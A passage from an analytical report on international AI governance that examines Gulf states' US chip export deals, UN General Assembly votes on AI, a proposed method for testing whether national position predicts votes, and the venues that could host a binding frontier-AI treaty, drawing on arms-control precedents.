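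Saudi Arabia works on AI through Humain, a company owned by its sovereign wealth fund. In November 2025 Elon Musk announced a 500-megawatt data centre with Humain. On the day Humain said it planned to buy 600,000 Nvidia chips, the U.S. Department of Commerce authorised the equivalent of up to 35,000 for Humain and the same number for the UAE's G42 (*Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports*). Bloomberg reported in *US Approval for Advanced Chips Boosts UAE, Saudi AI Ambitions* (2025) that both companies first had to meet security and reporting requirements.

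In October 2026, Humain and Nvidia announced a plan involving about 27,000 chips and up to 84 megawatts, or around 3 kilowatts per chip. The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026) reports that 50 of the 84 megawatts will serve an unnamed American customer. As a rough estimate, at the same power per chip, the 35,000 chips approved in 2025 would use only about 0.1 gigawatts, and Stargate UAE alone would need more than 300,000 chips.

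Qatar was the last to get its terms and received a larger number of chips at once. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar* (2026), dated 23 November, allows exports of up to 300,000 advanced chips through 2028. A third can go to QAI, the national AI company, and the rest to data centres that American companies run in Qatar.

| State | Main projects | Planned size | Chip terms in late 2026 |
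|---|---|---|---|
| UAE | Abu Dhabi campus, including Stargate UAE | 5 GW, of which Stargate is 1 GW | No licence for the government, G42, its subsidiary Core42 and eight American companies |
| Saudi Arabia | Humain's sites with xAI and Nvidia | 0.5 GW and 0.084 GW | Approval for up to 35,000 chips in 2025; security and reporting requirements |
| Qatar | Data centres for QAI and American companies | No official figure; about 0.9 GW at the Saudi ratio | Up to 300,000 chips through 2028; security rules and checks on customers |

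The UAE's licence-free treatment dates from July 2026, when the US government published the new rule in the Federal Register (*Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates*, 2026). The eight American companies include Microsoft, OpenAI, Google and xAI. Other Emirati buyers, including state-owned ones, still need a licence but can ask to join the list. Egan, Leiter and colleagues (2026) explain in *BIS Liberalizes Export Licensing Rules for Shipments to the UAE* that an exporter has to check that every end user is on the list, not just the buyer. Ata noted in *Major US boost for UAE* that the same rule made the UAE the first Arab state in one of Washington's most trusted export groups.

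G42 and Core42 hold this status only until 6 April 2027, unless they become American companies by then or receive new approval. Days after the rule took effect, Al Bayan's *«وول ستريت جورنال»: «جي 42» تبحث بيع أسهم إلى مستثمرين أمريكيين* (2026) cited a Wall Street Journal report that G42 was considering selling shares to American investors. A foreign supplier has thus given the UAE's leading AI company a reason to change its ownership, which is far more than any AI treaty now under discussion would require.

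American officials mainly fear that the chips will end up serving Chinese companies. Qatar's deal includes rules on both physical and remote access, because a Chinese developer could rent computing power in Doha without moving a chip. A further rule in November 2026 required data centres abroad to investigate who owns their customers, even indirectly. Johnson (2026) reports in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* that the rule also introduced new licences for sales to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, where Washington thinks chips are more likely to be diverted than in most countries. The list includes no Gulf state, but it does include Singapore, a founding member of the American-led supply-chain group Pax Silica, so joining an American-led group does not guarantee easier access to chips.

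The terms could still tighten. Hancock reports that senior members of both parties in Congress want chip controls in this year's defence bill.

### Washington first, other venues second

The Gulf states accept binding rules on AI in these bilateral chip deals, which set who may use the machines and who may inspect the records. *US Authorizes Chips for the UAE, Saudi Arabia* (Soliman, 2026) describes the sales as part of American "Compute Diplomacy". The Gulf states pay partly by investing in the United States. In *Statement by Ambassador Yousef Al Otaiba on U.S. Commerce Department Authorization* (Al Otaiba, 2025), the UAE's ambassador in Washington welcomed the chip approval and listed his country's spending on American data centres, energy and chipmaking.

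At home, all three governments have relied mainly on principles and rules for particular sectors. The UAE appointed a minister for AI in 2017 and published a charter of principles in 2024. Qatar's central bank has binding AI rules for the financial firms it supervises. Saudi Arabia's most unusual proposal is a 2025 draft law that would let foreign governments keep data in Saudi data centres under their own laws. Saudi Arabia could then offer foreign customers legal flexibility as well as cheap electricity. A country with this business model has little reason to support strict international rules on what those customers may do.

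Hosting events gives these governments visibility at little risk. Riyadh has held several Global AI Summits and has a centre for AI ethics linked to UNESCO, the UN's culture and science agency. Doha hosts large technology conferences, and Abu Dhabi has a university devoted to AI. In 2020 Saudi Arabia also helped found the Digital Cooperation Organization, an intergovernmental body based in Riyadh. It had grown to 16 members by 2025, including Pakistan, Nigeria and Greece. It offers members guidance and assessment tools for ethical AI but does not regulate. The UAE has not joined, perhaps because it competes with Saudi Arabia to be the region's technology centre.

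| Venue or text | UAE | Saudi Arabia | Qatar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pax Silica | Joined in January 2026 | Not a member in early 2026 | Joined in January 2026 |
| WAICO, first 37 signatories | No | No | No |
| BRICS | Member since 2024 | Invited in 2023 but never formally confirmed | No |
| Global Partnership on AI | No | Apparently joined in early 2026 | No |
| Digital Cooperation Organization | No | Founder and host | Member |
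| Bletchley and Seoul ministerial texts | Endorsed both | Endorsed both | Neither |
| Paris summit statement | Endorsed | No | No |

The UAE and Saudi Arabia also endorsed the Delhi declaration. None of the three appears on the published lists for November's Paris Call, though Bahrain does.

The Gulf states' decisions about WAICO, China's organisation in Shanghai, are the most revealing. Membership costs little and would have pleased China, an important buyer of Gulf oil, but Oman was the only Gulf monarchy to join. It has no chip deal on the scale of its neighbours'. Chip dependence is a plausible reason for the others to stay out, but Washington does not seem to have made staying out a formal condition, since Kazakhstan belongs to both WAICO and the US-led Pax Silica. Saudi Arabia, the UAE and Qatar were probably being cautious while they waited for approvals. Kuwait and Bahrain also stayed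 out, though they had no large deals to protect.

The Gulf states take positions much more freely in non-binding texts. All three belong to the Group of 77, whose joint statement in Geneva called for wider access to AI and did not mention human rights. Through BRICS, the UAE backed AI governance centred on the UN, which American officials reject. A UAE minister also signed September's call by Finland and Norway for control of frontier AI. The duties it proposes would fall mostly on American and Chinese developers, so Abu Dhabi gave up little by supporting them. Still, the signature shows that the UAE does not simply repeat American positions, even though it depends on American chips. Joining a binding AI venue that Washington opposes would have counted against the prediction for the Gulf states, but none of the three has done so.

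### Can a dependent state gain power from its position?

*Brokerage in the Black Box* (Tran, January 2026) offers a more hopeful view of dependence. It studies "technological swing states", middle powers with real technical capacity and ties to both the United States and China. Nobody can fully explain how a large AI model reaches its answers, and rival powers cannot check each other's claims about their systems. Governments therefore have to rely on audits, certificates and disclosure rules, and Tran argues that this gives influence to states that both sides trust to run them. Each power also has reason to court states that have not chosen a side, because it fears losing them to the other.

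Tran's examples were South Korea, Singapore and India. South Korea put off choosing between the two powers and won American waivers that let Samsung and SK Hynix keep equipping their factories in China. But in mid-2025 the Trump administration signalled that it might withdraw the waivers, and Tran conceded that leverage is fragile when it depends on one government's discretion.

G42 is a good test case because it once had ties to both China and the United States. It used equipment from the Chinese company Huawei, and its investment fund held shares in ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, while it also worked with American companies. American officials worried that their technology would reach China through G42. In late 2023 G42's chief executive, Peng Xiao, said the company would phase out Chinese hardware because it could not work with both sides. The fund also sold its Chinese holdings. Microsoft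 invested $1.5 billion in G42 in April 2024, and the chip approval and the licence-free status followed in 2025 and 2026.

G42 therefore got its chips by giving up its ambiguity, the opposite of what it should have done according to the theory. The theory doesn't fit the evidence on audits either. The Commerce Department keeps an export control officer in the UAE and will itself monitor compliance in Qatar, so neither state has become a trusted inspector for anyone. Uncertainty about what runs in a Gulf data centre has mostly given Washington a reason to ask for more access.

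The UAE conceded less than its company did. It remains in BRICS and trades heavily with China. In 2025, Washington supporters of the sales argued that a refusal would push Gulf buyers towards Huawei, so the risk of losing the UAE to China still gave it some leverage. Leber, Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy (2026), in *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline*, found it unclear what the United States got in return for the July rule, which may suggest that the Emiratis bargained well.

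But the UAE had other things to offer. The Commerce Department justified the rule by citing Emirati help during the American campaign against Iran, investment worth over $1 trillion and the country's improved trade controls. The Jerusalem Post's *US rewards UAE aid in Iran war with expanded access* presented the chips as a reward for the help against Iran. Reuters also linked the rule to American strategy towards Iran (Freifeld (2026), *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment*). Critics suspected that private interests had influenced the rule. It promises a favourable review for MGX, an Abu Dhabi state-backed fund that had used a digital currency from a Trump family-affiliated company for a $2 billion investment, according to ChinaTechNews' *Trump admin export rule benefits UAE firm MGX* (2026). Senator Elizabeth Warren demanded that the commerce secretary testify.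 The sequence of events does not prove an exchange of favours. With so many possible causes, the case is weak evidence that dependence itself produced the leverage.

### Would a training agreement need their signatures?

If an agreement limited the training of large models in some countries, developers could move their training runs to a country outside it, and the Gulf could soon host such runs. A chip of the kind approved in 2025 does roughly 2.5 quadrillion operations a second in a number format common in training. At 40% of that speed, 35,000 of them would pass 10²⁵ operations, the EU's threshold for the strictest duties, in a little over three days. A model trained with a hundred times as many operations would take them about eleven months, while a complete Stargate UAE could train it in about five weeks. The incentive to move would grow if American rules tightened. In *Trump's threat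 on AI data centres could be an opportunity*, Essaid (2026) already thought uncertain American policy might give Gulf companies an edge.

Washington could close much of this gap without asking the Gulf governments to sign anything. It could make a training limit a condition of supplying new chips, and American companies will operate many of the chips anyway, including two thirds of Qatar's allocation. A US–China agreement could therefore take effect in the Gulf as long as data centres there run on American chips. That would change if Chinese chips became good enough to replace them and China had enough to export.

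The United States and China would find it hard to arrange verification without the Gulf states that host AI data centers. Foreign inspectors can enter a building in Abu Dhabi only with the UAE's consent. American officials have obtained some access through the chip deals, but Beijing would be unlikely to accept an American assurance that nobody was training a forbidden model there. If an agreement depended on inspectors trusted by both powers, the Gulf hosts would have to join it, or at least sign separate agreements letting the inspectors in.

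The UAE has accepted limits on a technology in exchange for American cooperation before. In 2009 it signed a binding agreement with the United States not to enrich uranium or reprocess spent nuclear fuel, and it received American nuclear cooperation in return. It also accepted wider international inspections. Saudi Arabia also wanted American reactors but resisted making the same promise for years. If Washington ties access to chips to limits on AI training, the UAE will probably accept sooner than Saudi Arabia, which will probably ask for more in return.

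## How well does national position predict votes and signatures?

Governments can praise a venue without meaning to accept rules from it, so votes and signatures are better evidence of their preferences than speeches. But UN votes on AI are scarce because the General Assembly usually adopts AI resolutions without one, as it did with both 2024 resolutions and the one that created the Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue. The UN holds a recorded vote, in which it publishes each state's choice, only when a delegation asks for one, so the record covers only texts that somebody wanted to contest.

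Five such votes took place between October 2025 and November 2026. One was on the Panel's members, three were on military uses of AI and one was on a Russian draft about AI governance. None of the five texts limits what a developer may build.

### The vote on the Panel

On 12 February 2026 the General Assembly voted 117 to 2, with 2 abstentions, to appoint the Secretary-General's 40 chosen experts. The United States had asked for the recorded vote, and only Paraguay joined it in voting against. According to the UN's account of the meeting, the American delegate called the Panel and the Dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence" and told the organisation to concentrate on peace, human rights and humanitarian aid. Two of the experts, the computer scientist Vipin Kumar and the linguist Martha Palmer, were American, according to Lederer's Associated Press report, *UN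 approves 40-member scientific panel on the impact of artificial intelligence*.

Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. Ukraine supported the Panel but objected to one member, the Russian AI specialist Andrei Neznamov, because of his links to Russian state institutions. Its abstention is therefore not evidence of where it wants AI rules made.

The yes votes are almost as hard to interpret. Cyprus, speaking for the EU and 15 other states, stressed the Panel's independence. China wanted it to put capacity-building first. Uruguay, on behalf of the Group of 77 and China, wanted developing countries to help shape AI governance. These governments could all vote for the Panel despite their different hopes for it, because it has no power to decide between them.

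Another 72 member states cast no vote. The UN's account lists only the four that voted no or abstained, so China, India, the United Arab Emirates (UAE), Saudi Arabia and Qatar each either voted yes or did not vote. Those present more likely voted yes, since Uruguay had just expressed regret on behalf of their bloc that a vote was being held.

### Military AI

The three military texts came from the Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament. All member states sit on the committee and vote on each draft there before the full Assembly votes on it. The UN's *List of proposals contained in the report of the First Committee* (2025) records how each state voted in committee.

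The broadest of the three was a Dutch and South Korean resolution on AI in the military domain, which mainly set up informal talks in Geneva. The committee approved it by 163 votes to 5, with 5 abstentions. The United States, Russia, Israel, North Korea and Burundi voted against. China, India, Qatar and all 27 EU members voted in favour, Saudi Arabia abstained, and the UAE has no recorded vote. The full Assembly adopted it in December by 167 to 5, with the same five abstentions.

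The committee also voted separately on 14 of the resolution's paragraphs. The United States supported one, opposed eight and abstained on five. China voted for all 14, and Saudi Arabia abstained on all 14. India abstained on two paragraphs that only the United States opposed. India voted for the resolution as a whole, so its final vote does not show its hesitation over those two paragraphs.

Klare (2025) points out in *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* that the United States had voted for a similar resolution a year earlier. This time its delegation objected to a three-day meeting that would end in a written summary, warning of "a global governance regime designed to institute centralized control".

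### AI in nuclear command

Mexico sponsored a new resolution on AI in the systems that control nuclear weapons. The UN General Assembly used it to demand that humans keep control and oversight of those systems until the weapons are eliminated. The committee vote was 115 to 8, with 44 abstentions. The UN's *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* gives the final vote as 118 to 9, again with 44 abstentions.

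A country's AI developers and computing power explain little of this vote, but whether it has nuclear weapons explains much more. Of the nine states that have them, the United States, Russia, Britain, France, Israel and North Korea voted no, and China, India and Pakistan abstained. Qatar, Saudi Arabia and the UAE depend on American chips, but all three voted yes.

Among EU members, France voted no, 22 abstained, and Austria, Cyprus, Ireland and Malta voted yes. Those four are the only EU members outside NATO, and no NATO member voted yes. EU states share a single market and the same AI Act, so their position in AI cannot explain the split, but reliance on American nuclear protection can.

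The vote also allows a rare comparison of two venues on nearly the same subject. Neither the United States nor China voted for the UN text, a year after their presidents' Lima statement on human control of nuclear weapons. This fits the prediction that both would rather settle such matters with each other. The comparison is imperfect because the UN text covers warning and communications systems as well as the decision to launch, it mentions eliminating nuclear weapons, and the United States had a new president by then.

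A third resolution, on autonomous weapons, passed the Assembly by 164 votes to 6, with 7 abstentions. The United States and Russia voted against it, and China and Saudi Arabia abstained. The resolution encouraged work on "a set of elements for an instrument", with future negotiations in view, so it came closer to a binding agreement than the resolution on military AI. China voted for talks but abstained when a text moved towards obligations, as one would expect of a government that favours the UN as long as it imposes few constraints.

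### The Russian draft

The closest vote came in November 2026 in the Second Committee, which handles economic and development questions. Russia introduced a draft supporting the work of the Panel and the Dialogue, according to the Russian legal news agency RAPSI. The draft also affirmed the UN's role in bringing countries together to discuss non-military AI and development. The committee approved it by 79 votes to 57, with 47 abstentions, according to EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026), which took the figures from the UN's press release. The Russian online newspaper Vek gave 42 abstentions.

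The opponents' reasons had little in common.

- The United States said the draft favoured particular technologies and approaches.
- Ireland, speaking for the EU, said it departed from an earlier commitment and tried to influence a separate UN digital policy process before the substantive talks had begun.
- Britain said the vote itself proved that there was no consensus.
- Canada, speaking also for Australia and New Zealand, said its objections were mainly procedural.

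Japan, Norway, Paraguay and Switzerland also voted no. The United States and the EU voted the same way, even though the text supported two bodies that the EU had welcomed in February and the United States had voted against.

Russia's deputy ambassador, Dmitry Chumakov, claimed that the draft's supporters wanted to build their digital future without dictates from certain countries and corporations, according to the Russian news site Vesti. Mexico voted for the draft but asked governments to respect the mandates the Assembly had already given the Panel and the Dialogue. Zambia abstained because developing countries had no secure funding to take part properly in the next Dialogue.

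Developing countries were divided. Russia does not belong to the Group of 77, so at most 78 of the yes votes came from the group's 134 members, and more than 50 members must have abstained, voted no or stayed away. The draft would have received many more votes if every government without an AI industry backed any UN text on AI. EconoTimes does not report how China, India or the three Gulf states voted, so the vote tests only the predictions about the United States and Europe.

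### The score

The table lists these votes alongside the memberships and signatures described in the country sections. It includes the Panel's appointment and the Russian draft only where a government's choice is known.

| Actor | Prediction | Votes | Memberships and signatures | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | National law, clubs it leads, direct talks with China | No on all five texts | Leads Pax Silica; holds talks with China; endorsed the Delhi declaration; has not ratified the Council of Europe convention | Hit since 2025; does not explain its support for UN texts in 2024 |
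| China | UN venues and a body of its own; direct talks on frontier limits | Yes on military AI; abstained on nuclear command and autonomous weapons | Founded WAICO; holds talks with the United States | Hit |
| European Union | Binding law at home, then treaties that spread it | All 27 yes on military AI; 4 yes, 1 no and 22 abstentions on nuclear command; no on the Russian draft | Only signatory to ratify the Council of Europe convention | Hit on the treaty; miss on the nuclear vote |
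| India | Broad venues it can host or lead; voluntary commitments | Yes on military AI; abstained on nuclear command | Hosted the Delhi summit; joined Pax Silica; stayed out of WAICO | Hit, though nothing could have made it a miss |
| Gulf states | Deals with suppliers; many non-binding venues | All three yes on nuclear command; on military AI, Qatar yes, Saudi Arabia abstained, the UAE not recorded | Chip deals with Washington; UAE and Qatar in Pax Silica; none of the three in WAICO | Hit on memberships; votes follow no common line |

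The predictions are more accurate for memberships than for votes. This makes sense because joining a body or ratifying a treaty can impose lasting burdens, while a vote on a non-binding resolution usually imposes none. A government can use such a vote to please an ally, punish a rival or make a point about procedure.

National position's most serious failure as a predictor is the American vote on military AI, which changed from yes in 2024 to no in 2025. The sponsors and subject were the same, and American companies led the field in both years. The United States had also led the UN's first resolution on AI in March 2024, with China among the co-sponsors, according to the Morning Star. Attributing the change to higher financial stakes in 2025 looks like an after-the-fact explanation, because three days of talks about military AI threatened nobody's revenue.

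The EU's vote against the Russian draft is a less serious failure of prediction, because the EU's position was compatible with either vote. The EU favours binding law and the draft was not binding, so voting against it did not contradict its principles. The earlier argument that a weak UN text could undercut the AI Act also gives the EU a reason to oppose the draft. But the EU's support for the Panel would have explained a yes vote just as easily.

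States that joined both camps contradict the theory only if it requires each government to pick one venue. Kazakhstan joined Pax Silica and WAICO. Kenya and South Africa joined WAICO and signed the Finnish and Norwegian call for control of frontier AI. None of these texts forbids joining the others, so a government with few resources of its own gains by signing several. If membership became exclusive and governments still did not choose according to whom they depended on, that would count against the theory.

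### A new government, or a habit of voting no?

A change of government explains the American reversal better than national position does. The Biden administration voted yes, and the Trump administration voted no, citing its general distrust of international bodies.

That distrust extends well beyond AI. In the 2025 First Committee the United States cast the only votes against the Disarmament Commission's report, which passed 168 to 1, and a text on confidence-building in Central Africa. In November 2026 it opposed several texts on development and investment, according to EconoTimes' *UN committee approves 12 draft resolutions on development* (2026). It was one of three states to vote against a draft on sand and dust storms, because the text mentioned meetings hosted in Tehran. So the United States would probably have opposed the AI texts even if it had no AI companies.

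So the five American no votes all match the prediction but only weakly support the theory. American refusals outside the UN are better evidence. For instance, when the administration presses the G20 not to create AI institutions, it is objecting to AI governance in particular.

### Allies, sponsors and procedure

Loyalty to the United States doesn't explain much either. The other 31 NATO members all voted yes on military AI, while the United States voted no. None of them voted for the nuclear text, which the United States also opposed, but they had their own reason not to, because their defence depends on nuclear weapons.

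Political friendship may explain how some smaller states voted. Paraguay has no frontier developer and would gain from a UN that shared AI more widely, yet it voted against both the Panel and the Russian draft. Argentina voted against the nuclear text and abstained on military AI. Both governments are close to the Trump administration. But Paraguay also co-sponsored the resolution on military AI that Washington opposed, so it does not simply copy American votes.

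The sponsor's identity probably mattered more for the Russian draft. Many of the states that voted against it support Ukraine, and some would have been reluctant to give Moscow a diplomatic success on any subject. Their stated objections were procedural and not just a pretext, since Mexico raised a similar point about mandates while voting yes. One vote cannot separate the two explanations, because the draft was both Russian and procedurally awkward. If Mexico or Kenya introduced a nearly identical text, the difference in European votes would show how much the sponsor mattered.

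### What do the voters want?

Public opinion could explain where countries want AI rules made if governments followed it. Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 14,239 adults in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, Britain and the United States in December 2025. Respondents compared pairs of invented proposals for regulating AI, which varied at random in whether they put safety or innovation first, whether governments or companies were in charge, and whether the rules were national or international. This random variation let the researchers estimate how much each feature raised or lowered a proposal's chance of being chosen.

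Respondents cared most about safety. A proposal that put safety first was 12 percentage points more likely to win than one that put innovation first. The gap between international and national rules was about a quarter as large. Germans, Indians, Britons, Brazilians and South Africans preferred international rules, Chinese respondents preferred national ones, and Americans had no clear preference.

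Public opinion in the survey matches government policy poorly. China's government is the most vocal supporter of a UN role among the large powers, but the Chinese public would rather have national rules. Americans are indifferent about the venue, while their government is hostile to most international ones. The match is better for Germany and India, but those two governments disagree about binding law, which the survey did not cover directly. A single survey also cannot explain a vote that changed within a year.

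Lundgren and Tallberg suggest that the Chinese and American answers reflect their countries' competitive positions. If so, public opinion may partly result from national position rather than be a rival explanation. This is only a suggestion, since it rests on seven countries, none of them Gulf states.

### What five cases can show

Five actors are too few to separate the explanations. The United States and the EU differ in their AI industries, but also in their governments, attitudes to the UN and legal traditions, and any of these could explain their disagreement over binding law. China, India and the Gulf states add three more cases, but also at least three new differences.

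Hindsight can also bias the predictions. Anyone writing them in late 2026 already knows that China founded an organisation and that the EU ratified a convention, and can easily, without meaning to, choose the features of each country that point to those results. The theories predate these events, which helps a little, but somebody still had to decide how the theories apply to each country.

Some of the correct predictions could also hardly have failed. The prediction about India would have failed if India had ratified a treaty limiting AI development, but no such treaty exists. The prediction about the United States would have failed if Washington had backed a binding treaty open to all, but nobody has put one to a vote. China has never had to decide whether to accept UN inspectors in its AI laboratories.

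The other two hits can be roughly compared with chance. WAICO was open to every state, and about four in five stayed out. If the UAE, Saudi Arabia and Qatar had each decided at random at that rate, the chance of all three staying out would be 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about one half, so their absence is weak evidence that chip dependence kept them away. The Council of Europe's convention had 21 signatories, and only the EU had ratified it by October 2026. A random pick among the signatories would have been right about 5% of the time, which makes the EU's ratification the most impressive hit in the table. It is less impressive than that figure implies, however, because the EU was already applying most of the convention's duties through the AI Act.

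Comparisons within one case are more informative than the table as a whole. The United States reversed course on the same subject, with the same sponsors, after its government changed. EU members, which share the same AI law, split on nuclear command according to alliance membership. In both cases, something other than a country's place in AI made the difference.

### How to run a proper test

A better test would use every state and not just five actors. Its main difficulty is that states have general habits at the UN, and a researcher has to remove those before crediting AI with anything. The political scientists Michael Bailey, Anton Strezhnev and Erik Voeten offered a way to measure the habits in *Estimating Dynamic State Preferences from United Nations Voting Data* (2017). They placed each state on a single scale for each year, based on how it voted across all subjects. In simplified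 form:

**Support for a resolution = β × θ + chance**

Here θ is the state's place on the scale that year, and β is how sharply the resolution divides states along that scale. Each resolution has its own upper and lower thresholds. A state votes yes if its support is above the upper threshold, votes no if it is below the lower one, and abstains in between.

The thresholds matter because a state can change its vote without changing its views. Suppose β is 1, a text's thresholds are 0 and 1, and a state sits at 1.2 on the scale. It votes yes. If the sponsors toughen the text the next year and the thresholds rise to 0.5 and 1.5, the same state abstains. Bailey, Strezhnev and Voeten dealt with this by using resolutions that return each year in the same words, so that a changed vote means the state's position has moved. The two military AI resolutions were similar but not identical, so a researcher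 would first check how much of the American change came from new wording.

The test itself would take four steps.

1. Estimate each state's place on the scale from votes that have nothing to do with AI.
2. Use those places to predict its votes on AI.
3. Add facts about its position, such as computing power, reliance on foreign chips, market size and seats in existing bodies, along with its ties to the sponsor and whether it has nuclear weapons.
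4. Check whether the added facts improve predictions of votes that the researcher did not use to build the model.

If national position does not improve the prediction at the fourth step, states are voting on AI much as they vote on other issues. Based on evidence from 2025 and 2026, that seems likely for the United States and less likely for China, whose votes changed with what each text called for.

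The data would have limits even then. Five votes by 193 states give at most 965 choices, and these are far from independent, since EU members often vote as a bloc. More than a third of the members cast no vote on the Panel, and a researcher would have to decide whether they were indifferent, wanted to avoid giving offence or had no diplomat present. The effect of having frontier developers is harder to study because almost all of them are in the United States and China, and no statistical method can separate it from the effects of whatever else is peculiar to those two countries. Chip dependence, market size and seats in existing bodies vary across many more states, so a large study could produce useful findings about those.

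Researchers could add cases by recording which venue each country named in its speeches and comparing that with the country's position. Xinhua's *UN General Assembly concludes general debate* (2026) reported that 128 of the 194 delegations that spoke in September had raised AI, up from five four years earlier. Speeches do not require anyone to call a vote, and they have no rival sponsors to complicate the comparison. But they commit a country to little, and a minister can praise the UN in New York while the trade ministry negotiates for chips elsewhere.

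The clearest evidence would come from an experiment with officials, modeled on Lundgren and Tallberg's survey. Diplomats and regulators from many countries would see the same draft rule assigned to different venues, such as a UN treaty, a G7 code or a US–China agreement. If the venue affected the answers of officials from chip-dependent countries more than those of other officials, that would support the idea that national position shapes where countries want rules made. Survey answers are not binding, so researchers would still want to compare them with later ratifications. They should publish their predictions before May 2027, when governments at the Global Dialogue have to agree on a common text.

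## Which venue could host a binding agreement on frontier AI?

No government has yet opened formal negotiations on a treaty that would bind frontier AI developers. Any venue for such negotiations would have to meet five conditions.

1. The United States and China both take part, because a text that bound only one of them would favour the other.
2. The venue can adopt binding text, or its members can sign and ratify what they negotiate there.
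3. The parties can check that the others comply.
4. No third country can block the result.
5. The venue can finish in time. The scores below use the end of 2030 as the deadline, because a text that took much longer would probably describe obsolete technology.

In the table, 2 means a venue meets the condition, 1 means it could do so with changes its members might accept, and 0 means it fails.

| Venue | Both leaders | Binding text | Checks | No outside veto | By 2030 | Total | Main reason |
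|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US–China deal, later opened to others | 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 9 | The two already talk, but neither has accepted inspections |
| UN Security Council | 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 7 | Its decisions can bind all UN members, but Russia, France or Britain can veto them |
| New agency like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) | 0 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 6 | Inspection would be its purpose, but Washington rejects such bodies |
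| Geneva summit, 2027 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 5 | Both endorsed the Delhi text, but summits adopt only voluntary ones |
| Allied club, such as the G7 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 5 | Members could move quickly, but China is outside |
| UN-mandated negotiation | 0 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 4 | A majority can start one without Washington, but it would take years |
| G20 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 4 | It works by consensus and adopts political declarations |
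| Protocol to the Council of Europe convention | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 3 | One party could keep China out |
| WAICO | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 3 | The United States is absent, and the tasks are training and standards |

The zeros matter more than the totals because failing one condition is enough to stop an agreement. Only the US–China deal has no zeros. If a future American president embraced the UN, a UN-mandated negotiation would score higher, but it would probably still finish too late.

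The Security Council's high total is partly misleading. In April 2004 the Council required every state to pass laws keeping weapons of mass destruction from terrorists, seven months after President George W. Bush proposed the idea. That resolution restrained private groups that no permanent member wanted to protect, whereas a rule on frontier developers would restrain companies that the United States and China want to protect, and both countries have a veto. The Council would be more useful for extending a deal that others had made. In July 2015 it endorsed the Iran nuclear agreement six days after the negotiators finished it.

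The Council of Europe has a binding AI convention, but China is not a member. Once the convention takes effect, China can join only if every existing party agrees, because it did not help to write it. The G20 includes both the United States and China, and Britain, which takes over the presidency after the United States, wants to broker an AI agreement there. But the G20 could at most ask another body to negotiate a treaty.

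### Treaties that a few powers wrote first

The highest-scoring option has good precedents. By July 1963, the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union had been discussing a nuclear test ban for nearly five years and were stuck on how many inspections of suspected underground tests to allow. They then left underground tests out and finished the text in Moscow in under two weeks. The treaty banned tests in the air, in space and under water, which each side could detect from outside the other's territory. The three governments opened it to all states in August, and it took effect in October. More than 120 states eventually joined. France and China refused and kept testing in the atmosphere, France until 1974 and China until 1980.

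The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty took longer because the United States and the Soviet Union needed other states to give something up. In August 1967 they gave a disarmament committee in Geneva identical drafts that left the article on inspections blank because they had not agreed on it. The other members pressed for stronger promises on disarmament and access to civilian nuclear technology. The General Assembly endorsed the result in June 1968, by 95 votes to 4 with 21 abstentions, and the treaty took effect in March 1970. If the United States and China proposed a frontier AI deal in the same way, other governments would probably ask for models and computing power in return.

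The two superpowers submitted identical drafts again in August 1971, for the Biological Weapons Convention. It opened for signature in April 1972 and took effect in March 1975 without any inspections. The Soviet Union then expanded a secret biological weapons programme that employed tens of thousands of people, which Russia did not admit until 1992. A frontier AI agreement written by the two leading AI countries could fail in the same way if they left verification until later.

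A deal between two countries can also spread if others copy it. After the September talks, the consultant George Chen said that the proposed warning mechanism "sets a precedent that other countries may follow" (Sedensky, 2026, *Bessent*).

### Treaties made without the leading powers

Governments can start negotiating without waiting for the leading powers, as they did on landmines. In May 1996, consensus-based talks on landmines produced new restrictions but no ban. That October, Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, invited every government that wanted a ban to return to Ottawa in December 1997 and sign one. Delegates wrote the text in Oslo under rules that allowed decisions by a two-thirds majority. The United States asked for exceptions, including one for Korea, failed to get them and withdrew. In December, 122 states signed, and the ban took effect in March 1999.

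The supporters of the Finnish and Norwegian call for control of frontier AI could try the same thing. By November they numbered 32 states and the European Commission, according to Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026). But Finland's own exit from the landmine ban shows the weakness of a treaty without the main powers. It left in January 2026, at about the same time as four other neighbours of Russia, because Russia had never joined.

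International tax negotiations moved from a small venue, the OECD, to a large one, the UN. The OECD had led talks on taxing multinational companies, and African governments thought rich countries dominated those talks. In November 2023, the African governments won a vote in a General Assembly committee, by 125 to 48 with 9 abstentions, to begin work on a UN tax convention. Most EU states voted no, then abstained a year later when the Assembly approved the negotiating terms. The United States walked out of the first session in February 2025. The draft is due in late 2027, four years after the first vote.

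The UN convention on cybercrime is the closest parallel to last month's AI vote. The Russian resolution that started negotiations on the convention passed in December 2019 by 79 votes to 60, with 33 abstentions, almost the same margin as the Russian AI draft. The Assembly adopted the finished treaty without a vote five years later, and states began signing it in Hanoi in October 2025. The United States attended the ceremony but did not sign. The Russian AI draft does not start treaty talks, but a similar majority could start them later. On the same timetable, negotiations that began in late 2027 would finish in 2032.

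### Bridgetown and the vacancy at the top of the UN

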